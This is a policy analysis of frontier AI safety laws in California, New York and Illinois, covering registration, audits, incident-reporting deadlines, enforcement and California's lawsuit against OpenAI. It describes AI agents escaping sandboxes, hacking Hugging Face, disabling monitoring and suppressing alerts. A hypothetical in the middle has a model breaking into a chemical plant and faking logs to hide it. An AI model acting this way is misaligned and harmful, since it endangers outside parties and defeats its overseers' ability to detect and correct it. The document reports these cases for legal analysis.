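From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of running New York's law before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California has no such requirement. According to Public.Law's copy of the state code, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must include the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

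The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies, which must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did at any time in the previous five years. A company with publicly traded shares must name only owners of 50% or more, and many have none. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statute excludes contact details from that list but does not specify whether owners' names will appear on it.

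The fees pay for the new office. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the office as one of the law's additions to California's model. After a hearing, the office can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for filing false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. Illinois adopted nearly the same system, also starting in January 2027, but requires annual renewal.

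### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois will require an outsider to check whether a developer keeps its promises. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license or approve auditors. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has some reason to avoid a harsh report.

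The statute limits the audit to "this Section", which sets the requirements for the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries, and bans false statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole law, but incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would therefore have to check whether Alder followed the incident procedure in its own framework, but not whether it reported an incident within 72 hours.

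The audit covers compliance, not whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe. It should still uncover violations that outsiders could not see, such as a promised test that the company never ran. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted framework. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The auditor still has more access than the public, but less than under proposals for auditors to work inside the companies.

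The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

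The audit provisions give officials no express right to the unredacted report. But the legislature exempted unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through investigations. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty. The statute sets no separate penalty for a bad result, but the attorney general could use the findings as evidence that the developer violated its framework.

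Developers may have difficulty finding auditors by 2028. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or financial independence. The statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards were not written for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

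### Why California and New York have no audit

The Assembly committee said audits were removed from SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The removal looks like a political concession, since the committee acknowledged that the audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

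New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025. Their reason is less clear. Restoring the requirement became harder in later negotiations because Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with nearly the exact text of SB 53, which by then had no audit requirement. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators secured only a handful of additions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

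### One incident in three states

Suppose that in March 2027 Alder Labs is using an unreleased frontier model to maintain its software. The model breaks into the control system of a chemical plant beside a town and hides this from Alder's staff.

| Time | Hours since first alert | What happens | Effect under the three laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | 0 | Alder's monitoring system flags missing activity logs. Engineers suspect a fault. | None yet |
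| Monday, 17:00 | 8 | An engineer finds that the model deleted the logs and wrote false ones. | An official could argue that the 72 hours start now |
| Tuesday 2 March, 11:00 | 26 | Recovered logs show that the model was hiding attempts to break into the plant. | The 72 hours have clearly started in New York and Illinois, and probably the 15 days in California |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | 49 | Alder learns that the model got in and switched off a pressure alarm. | The 24 hours to warn an authority start in all three states |
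| Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | 73 | Alder has warned police near the plant. | The 24 hours end |
| Thursday, 15:00 | 78 | Alder's safety committee formally decides that this was a critical safety incident. | New York's other starting point |
| Friday 5 March, 11:00 | 98 | Alder files in New York and Illinois. | The 72 hours end, counted from Tuesday |
| Sunday 7 March, 15:00 | 150 | | New York's 72 hours would end here if they ran only from the formal decision |
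| Wednesday 17 March | | Alder files in California. | The 15 days end, counted from Tuesday |

If an official persuaded a court that Alder had enough information on Monday evening, the New York and Illinois deadlines would have passed on Thursday at 17:00, making Alder's Friday reports late. Alder could avoid that argument by filing a brief report on Thursday and amending it later. The same short text, stating that the incident involved internal use, would probably work for all three states. By Friday, Alder would have been required to notify only one of the three states' attorneys general, Illinois's.

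None of these deadlines would apply if the model had broken into the plant without hiding anything from Alder and workers had restored the alarm before anyone was hurt. With no deception, injury or billion-dollar loss, the event would not be a critical safety incident, and even the 24-hour warning is required only for such incidents. These three laws would not require Alder to warn the plant, though other laws might.

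Alder's executives might also wrongly decide that a software fault caused the missing logs. A safety engineer who disagreed could go to the attorney general in California or Illinois and be protected by that state's AI law, but an engineer in New York would have to rely on general labor law for protection.

### What the public will learn, and when

People living near the plant might hear about the incident from the police or from Alder, but the AI laws would not require anyone to tell them. The first official account would probably come in an annual report months later.

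From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report to the legislature and the governor on critical safety incidents. Its first report will cover those it has reviewed since the law took effect. The information must be anonymised and, if there were several incidents, combined. Johnson (2025), a technology reporter at CalMatters, noted that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. The California attorney general must produce a similar report on what covered employees have disclosed, also from January 2027.

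The hypothetical March 2027 incident would come too late for California's first report and would normally appear in the report due in January 2028. New York's first report is due the same month, and Illinois's is due by 1 January 2029. New York and Illinois will also anonymise the incidents, but their agencies may add recommended changes to the law and any other information they consider relevant to frontier model safety.

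Anonymity may be hard to maintain because only a few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES described a break-in at a chemical plant, reporters could probably work out which company was responsible, so the office may keep its descriptions general. A report that listed no incidents could mean that nothing serious had happened, or that companies had suffered thefts and escapes that fell outside the definition.

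New York's and Illinois's lists of registered developers will probably be the first official information that names companies. The lists can begin in 2027 but will contain no safety findings. Those will come later, from the Illinois audits. The Illinois statute sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first redacted reports could appear in 2028 or 2029.

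## Who enforces the laws and what is left to their judgement

Each state's attorney general enforces the main duties of its frontier AI law in court. Other agencies receive incident reports, register developers and, in New York, write rules. The statutes specify which breaches carry a penalty and cap the amount. Officials decide whether to investigate a suspected breach, whether to sue and how large a penalty to seek.

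### What enforcement discretion means

Enforcement discretion is officials' freedom to decide whether, when, against whom and under which law to act. They need some discretion because no office has enough staff to pursue every breach. American courts rarely order an attorney general to bring a case. If a developer files an incident report two days late, the attorney general may lawfully sue, send a warning letter or do nothing.

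Rulemaking is a separate power, because a rule binds every company it covers and an agency normally has to give public notice and invite comments before adopting one. New York's new AI office would be making a rule if it required every framework to name the outside laboratories that test a developer's models. The state's attorney general would be using discretion by deciding to look first at developers that name none. That decision would not change the law, and the next attorney general could drop it immediately. Officials may also publish guidance, which explains how they read a law or plan to enforce it but does not bind companies or courts as a rule does.

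Before suing, an attorney general must interpret the statute, for example by deciding what makes a statement "materially" misleading. The judge then decides whether that interpretation is right, and an appeal court's ruling also binds later attorneys general. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in full by the policy database AGORA), which should help California in a close case. New York's amended RAISE Act has no such clause.

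An official who sues one company and leaves another alone is usually exercising ordinary discretion, though people often call this selective enforcement. It becomes unlawful when the official picks the target for a reason the Constitution forbids, such as race, religion or protected speech. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco officials who had refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners while granting them to nearly everyone else who applied. A company that raises selective enforcement as a defence generally has to show that officials spared comparable violators and had a forbidden motive.

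Alder could not defeat a lawsuit merely by showing that a rival had also broken its own framework. It would have a much better argument if internal emails showed that the attorney general chose to sue Alder because its chief executive had spoken against the attorney general's re-election, but such evidence is hard to get. It is also difficult to compare Alder's treatment with that of other developers, because there are so few large ones and each writes its own framework.

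### The offices in the three states

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can fine a company without suing | No office under SB 53 | DIGIT, for registration failures | Emergency management agency, for registration failures |
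| Can make rules under the law | Cal OES, only to accept federal reporting standards | DIGIT, to carry out the whole law | No general power; the agency lists accepted federal standards on its website |
| Pays for administration | SB 53 creates no fee | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

In California, Cal OES, which is under the governor, collects and reviews incident reports, while the attorney general brings lawsuits. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general the job of collecting and reviewing the reports as well, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Under the enacted law, the attorney general directly receives only the reports that employees choose to send.

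The separation matters most for the regular summaries of risks from models a company uses internally. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the clause does not mention these summaries. Cal OES must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". California's attorney general may therefore have to ask the developer for a summary. In New York, DIGIT may forward both the reports and the summaries, and must consider sending both to the attorney general.

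A third California agency, the Department of Technology, can recommend changes to the law's definitions but cannot make them. The text says the department must "make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions. Where the drafters wanted to let an agency make binding rules, they wrote that it "may adopt regulations", as they did for Cal OES. Commentators have disagreed about whether the department can change the definitions, possibly because an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update them.

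The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is one of two teams New York created in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Gilman had run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. Staff from the Department of Financial Services with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time employees were to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November.

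The other team works for Attorney General Letitia James, who announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on 17 November. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James said hiring was under way, but gives neither a headcount nor a budget. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and must also help enforce laws on chatbots that respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. The unit will also write policy proposals and advise other investigators in the office. Complaints from parents about chatbots are likely to be far more common than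 evidence that a developer broke its framework, so Phillips will have to decide how much of a small team's time to reserve for catastrophic risk.

The fees that large developers pay in New York cover the cost of "administering the obligations" in the RAISE Act. The Department of Financial Services collects them, and the statute does not assign a share to the attorney general. Unless legislators or the two offices arrange otherwise, ASSET will probably depend on the attorney general's ordinary budget. DIGIT could then be well funded to receive reports while the attorney general's office, which can sue over them, is short of staff.

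Illinois relies more on its attorney general, who sees every incident report. Any civil penalties collected under the Illinois Act go into a fund of the attorney general's office, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The money could help pay for later cases but also gives the office a financial reason to prefer a penalty to a warning. The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws do not specify where the money goes.

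### New York's power to make rules

DIGIT is the only one of these offices with a broad power to make rules. The New York State Senate's text authorises it to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider new reporting or publication duties that would serve safety and transparency. The statute gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, developers' plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of frameworks sent directly to the office.

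DIGIT could use this power to reduce its own discretion and the attorney general's. A rule could define how much detail a framework needs, or which of the two possible starting points applies to the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Developers would then know the standard in advance, and a court could apply the rule rather than rely on an official's opinion.

Hochul said in September that the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down a model, Spangler reports. DIGIT could probably require a developer to publish whether it has one. A rule requiring the developer to build one would be harder to justify, because the extra duties that the statute mentions all concern information. Legislators would probably have to add that requirement themselves.

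California gave its officials much less rulemaking power. Cal OES can make rules only to accept federal reporting standards, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to make rules. The Illinois act has no general rulemaking clause either, though a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, provided for rules by the attorney general. In both states, the meaning of most unclear terms will depend on what attorneys general argue and what judges accept.

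### Opening an inquiry

None of the three statutes requires an attorney general to investigate. Illinois comes closest, because its attorney general must review each incident report that a developer files. In California and New York, only the agency that receives the reports must review them. New York's agency, DIGIT, then decides whether to pass a report on, and may weigh how severe the incident was, whether the danger continues and whether other agencies need to coordinate. DIGIT's staff answer to the governor, not to the attorney general, so DIGIT and the attorney general's office may disagree about which incidents deserve attention.

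An attorney general can also begin an inquiry from a news story, a watchdog's complaint or an employee's tip. In September 2026, James's office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so a tip about conduct that had already ended could support a case only under another law, but it could still help the office decide what to investigate when the act took effect in January.

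State attorneys general might one day receive reports filed in other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential safety reports. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include agencies in other states. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, so California officials could learn of an incident from New York more than a week before the developer has to tell them.

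### What to demand from the company

The statutes contain no subpoena clause, so attorneys general have to rely on their general powers. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. California's Government Code allows the attorney general to issue one during an investigation, before any lawsuit, and the company can ask a court to narrow it.

Investigators must judge how much to ask for. An investigator who suspects that Alder skipped a promised safety test could request only the test report. If Alder cannot produce it, that may be enough evidence of a breach. The investigator could instead demand two years of messages among Alder's safety staff, which might reveal whether executives knew about the missing test. Answering the larger demand could cost Alder more in legal fees than the penalty for the breach, even if the state never sues.

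New York's original RAISE Act would have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, MultiState reports. The final law does not include that right of access, and it sets no deadline for a developer's registered contacts to answer official inquiries.

### Whether to sue

An attorney general can seek the main penalties only from a large frontier developer and only for breaches that the law lists. In California and New York, these are failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Illinois adds failing to have the yearly audit done. The lists omit some duties. For example, Alder must keep the unredacted text of its framework for five years, but the penalty clauses would not cover deleting it after one.

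Officials and companies could disagree about what "compliant" means. A framework that omits one of the ten required subjects is plainly not compliant. Outside New York, it is less clear whether a framework complies if it covers each subject in a single vague sentence.

New York's attorney general "may bring a civil action", while in California a developer that commits a listed breach "shall be subject to" a penalty. The California wording makes the company liable if the state wins, but it does not appear to oblige the attorney general to sue. If the attorney general declines, nobody else, including a competitor or an injured person, can sue for the penalty. New York and Illinois also expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts.

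Two offices can act on the same breach when a company fails to register. Suppose Alder operates a frontier model in New York for 30 days in 2027 before filing its disclosure statement. DIGIT could fine it $1,000 a day, or $30,000 in total, after a hearing. The statement is also a document the act required Alder to send, so the attorney general could apparently sue for up to $1 million as well. Under the statute, DIGIT's fine is in addition to "any other penalty or liability". Illinois uses nearly the same wording, so its agency and attorney general would have the same choice.

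SB 53 sets no deadline for filing a lawsuit, so California's general one-year limit on suits to recover a penalty owed to the state would probably apply. An attorney general who spends 14 months deciding whether a framework was misleading might then have to sue under a different law.

### Which law to use

All three acts leave other laws in force, so the attorney general can choose among them or combine several in one case, as California's had to consider before suing OpenAI. The main alternatives are general consumer-protection statutes. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices by companies of any size. It differs from SB 53 in ways that could decide which one an official prefers:

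| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Court order to stop or change a practice | The penalty clause provides none | Available |
| False statements made in good faith | Allowed if also reasonable | No general exception |
| Time limit for suing | Probably one year | Four years |
| Companies the state can penalise | Large frontier developers | Any business |

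A company would have to violate the Unfair Competition Law 400 times to face a penalty as large as the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A company that misled thousands of customers could easily reach that number, but one that secretly broke a single promise about an unreleased model could not. An official who mainly wants Alder to change its conduct may still prefer the Unfair Competition Law, because it lets a judge order the change. Birch AI is too small for SB 53's penalties, so the state would need another law to penalise it for a false statement about catastrophic risk.

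The Unfair Competition Law also treats the breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. An attorney general might therefore prove a breach of SB 53 and then ask for an order under the Unfair Competition Law. Alder could answer that the Legislature chose a civil penalty as the only remedy for these breaches. The state would have a good reply, since SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

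New York's Executive Law similarly lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. This could matter for the ban on operating a frontier model in the state without registering. DIGIT can impose only financial penalties for a breach, but the attorney general might persuade a judge to order the company to stop operating the model until it registers, which would worry the company far more than a penalty of $1,000 a day.

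### How to count violations

The caps are low for companies of this size, but they apply to each violation:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | None | None | None |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Amount depends on | Severity | Severity | Severity |

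California's enacted law does not raise the maximum fine for repeated violations. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes fines of up to $10 million for them, which was the maximum before legislators amended the bill.

None of the statutes defines a violation. Suppose Alder publishes a framework in January 2028, when the framework duties apply in all three states. The document states that two outside laboratories test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Alder has never hired either laboratory. Over the next 100 days, it releases three models without outside tests, and each transparency report repeats the claim. An official could count this in at least four ways:

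| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each duty broken: publishing a compliant framework, making no misleading statement, following the framework | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each act: one framework, three untested releases, three misleading reports | 7 | $7 million | $19 million |
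| Each day the framework was online | 100 | $100 million | $298 million |

For *n* violations, the maximum penalty is *n* × $1 million in California and $1 million + (*n* − 1) × $3 million in each of the other two states. All three states could sue over the same framework, and the laws do not require one state to deduct what another has collected. Alder's maximum total penalty would be $3 million if each state counted one violation and $45 million if each state counted every act as a separate violation.

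Alder would argue for one violation, because it published one false claim and everything else followed from it. The attorney general would probably prefer to count each act, which seems the fairest description of what Alder did. Alder made a new decision each time it released a model, and it could have commissioned the tests or corrected the claim before any of the three releases. Counting each duty has some support in the law's text, since any one of the listed breaches is enough for a penalty, but a judge may hesitate to penalize Alder three times for the same statement.

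The argument for counting framework violations by the day looks weakest in New York and Illinois. Legislators there wrote a penalty "for each day" into the registration rules but left those words out of the main penalty clause, so they probably did not intend a daily count for frameworks. SB 53 has no daily penalty, so the same inference can't be drawn from it.

California courts have faced the same gap in consumer law. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill Corp.)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court had to apply a cap per violation without a definition of a violation. It counted one violation for each person the sellers had misled, rather than one for each false claim. A judge could hardly apply that method to SB 53, because the federal and state constitutions forbid excessive fines. If 10,000 people read Alder's framework, the maximum would be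 $10 billion, more than three times Alder's yearly revenue. Still, the case shows that California judges will devise a way to count violations when the legislature has not provided one.

The New York and Illinois statutes are also unclear about when the $3 million cap applies. It covers each "subsequent violation", but the statutes do not specify what the violation must follow. The phrase could mean any later violation, which is the reading used in the table, or only a violation that comes after a court has found the first one. On the second reading, Alder's seven acts would carry a maximum of $7 million in each state instead of $19 million, and the higher cap would affect only companies that break the law again after losing a case. The second row of the table is doubtful on either reading, because a single sentence that breaks three duties breaks them all at the same time.

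The statutes therefore do not settle the counting. DIGIT might be able to settle it for New York by rule, under its power to implement the act. Elsewhere, the first attorney general to bring such a case will propose a number, and the court will decide whether the statute allows it.

### What penalty to seek

Within the caps, the size of the penalty depends on the "severity of the violation", which the statutes do not define. An official could measure severity by the harm that followed, the harm that might have followed, or how much the company's executives knew. These measures can disagree. If Alder deliberately hid a model's attempt to break into a chemical plant and nobody was hurt, the actual harm was small but the danger and dishonesty were great. If an employee forgot to report a fatal incident, the harm was great but there might have been no dishonesty.

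The attorney general proposes a penalty and the court sets it. New York law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the alleged harm. Alder could use this to seek a smaller penalty if a customer had switched off a safeguard before an accident. The argument would help Alder less if the violation were its own false statement, because making one is a violation whether or not it causes harm.

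Judges can offset a high count of violations by setting a lower penalty for each one if the violations were not severe. A court could accept that Alder committed seven violations in California and still set $200,000 for each, for a total of $1.4 million. But the penalty for even the most severe violation cannot exceed the $1 million cap, so a method that counts more violations matters most in the worst cases. Alder has revenue of $3 billion a year and takes in $1 million about every three hours. If the state can prove only one violation, the maximum penalty will be minor for Alder however serious the breach was, and the publicity from a lawsuit may hurt the company more.

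### Whether to settle

The statutes have no provisions on settlement, so the attorney general can negotiate almost any terms that the company will accept. A settlement is quicker and more certain than a trial, and it spares both sides the cost of one. It can also include promises that a court could not order under the penalty clause. California's attorney general could agree to a smaller payment if Alder hired an independent auditor for three years. Alder would then have an audit duty that legislators removed from SB 53.

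Alder might agree to settle even if it expected to win, because a trial could put its internal messages on the public record. The attorney general might agree because losing could produce a ruling that a vague promise in a framework is unenforceable, which would weaken the law against every developer. A settlement would leave that question open.

If the first few cases all ended in settlements, the law would remain unclear because no court would have decided what counts as a violation or how to measure its severity. Other developers would study the settlement terms for signs of what officials expect, although those terms would bind only the companies that signed them.

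## California's investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack that the company's experimental models carried out in July. SB 53 had been in force all year, but the complaint's heading lists two older and broader laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

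In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two unreleased models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. Agents running on those models (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

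A month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had once opposed. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also proposed that serious incidents include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would have met that definition even if no one was hurt.

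### From inquiry to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. He was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

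In 2025 Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement in which the company made security commitments. According to Shopifreaks, these included an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. The agreement might have given Bonta another way to press OpenAI, but the complaint's caption does not refer to it.

On 30 September, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to "incidents" in the plural, so the inquiry by then covered more than the Hugging Face incident. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.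 Reports emerged the same day that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Bonta filed the lawsuit 47 days after serving the subpoena, which is quick for a dispute over technical records. He says OpenAI had handed over little of value by then. An attorney general who thinks a company has answered a subpoena poorly can ask a judge to enforce it. Suing gave Bonta access to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

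### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees. It also names "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder for defendants the state may identify later. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

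Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents worked together in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments, and that it used an environment with exploitable flaws to test models it knew to be dangerous. For weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

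Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak.

The state alleges that agents broke into or attacked not only Hugging Face but also databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases that hold health information. It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

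The most widely reported figure is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI recently admitted this to the office, so the company may find it hard to dispute. But the figure counts losses of control, not cyberattacks on outsiders. Some may have been brief and harmless, and others as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were comparable.

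Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state sued before it knew what had happened in most of the 80 cases.

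Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state also seeks financial penalties.

### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognised. He told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information. That conflicts with the allegation of stonewalling, and a court may have to decide which account is right. In his published remarks,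 Pusateri does not deny the attack or the figure of 80.

OpenAI has some grounds for saying the problem is general, given the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), a report on the lawsuit for the cybersecurity site CyberScoop, mentions that testimony.

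But sharing a problem with other developers would not excuse a company for misleading people about how well it was handling that problem. Bonta's case also rests on facts particular to OpenAI, such as the warning signs it allegedly missed and how it answered his subpoenas. His office said in October that it was continuing to monitor the rest of the industry, so it has not ruled out cases against others.

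In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Press coverage up to early December did not report a formal answer from OpenAI or any ruling, although the court's docket may contain filings that journalists had not covered.

### The Unfair Competition Law

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove that a business practice was either unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, that a particular customer relied on its statements, or that anyone lost money. Unfairness is the least settled of the three. Courts have applied several tests for it, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

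The Straits Times quotes the state as objecting to misleading statements, "deficient safety procedures" and the known testing of a dangerous product. The first objection fits the ban on fraudulent practices, while the other two fit the ban on unfair practices better. OpenAI could respond to the unfairness claim by arguing that its tests were useful, since a developer has to find out what a model can do before releasing it. Bonta could answer that the same tests would have been just as useful in a working sandbox.

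If the state wins, a judge can order OpenAI to stop or change a practice and to return money it obtained from people through the practice. California law also lets the attorney general ask for disgorgement, an order to surrender profits even when they do not match identifiable customers' losses. Civil penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, and in setting them the judge must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was and how much the defendant can afford.

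The total penalty depends mostly on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court counted each person misled, as California's Supreme Court did in the encyclopedia case, and OpenAI had misled a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything close to that, but the higher maximum would give the state much more leverage in settlement talks.

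### Public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Examples include a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke and a building that attracts crime.

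The section cited in the complaint's caption lets public officials abate a public nuisance, which means ending it or removing its effects. The general nuisance provisions set no civil penalty, and a state that sues on behalf of the public normally obtains abatement instead of damages. Abatement can still be expensive. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeal court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had to pay to abate lead paint in older homes because they had promoted the paint decades earlier knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

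Bonta's claim stretches public nuisance law further than the lead paint case did, because most of the harm he describes has not happened. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before it causes damage, but it will want evidence that the damage is likely. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company is a private wrong to that company, and that it has since fixed the weaknesses, so there is nothing left to abate.

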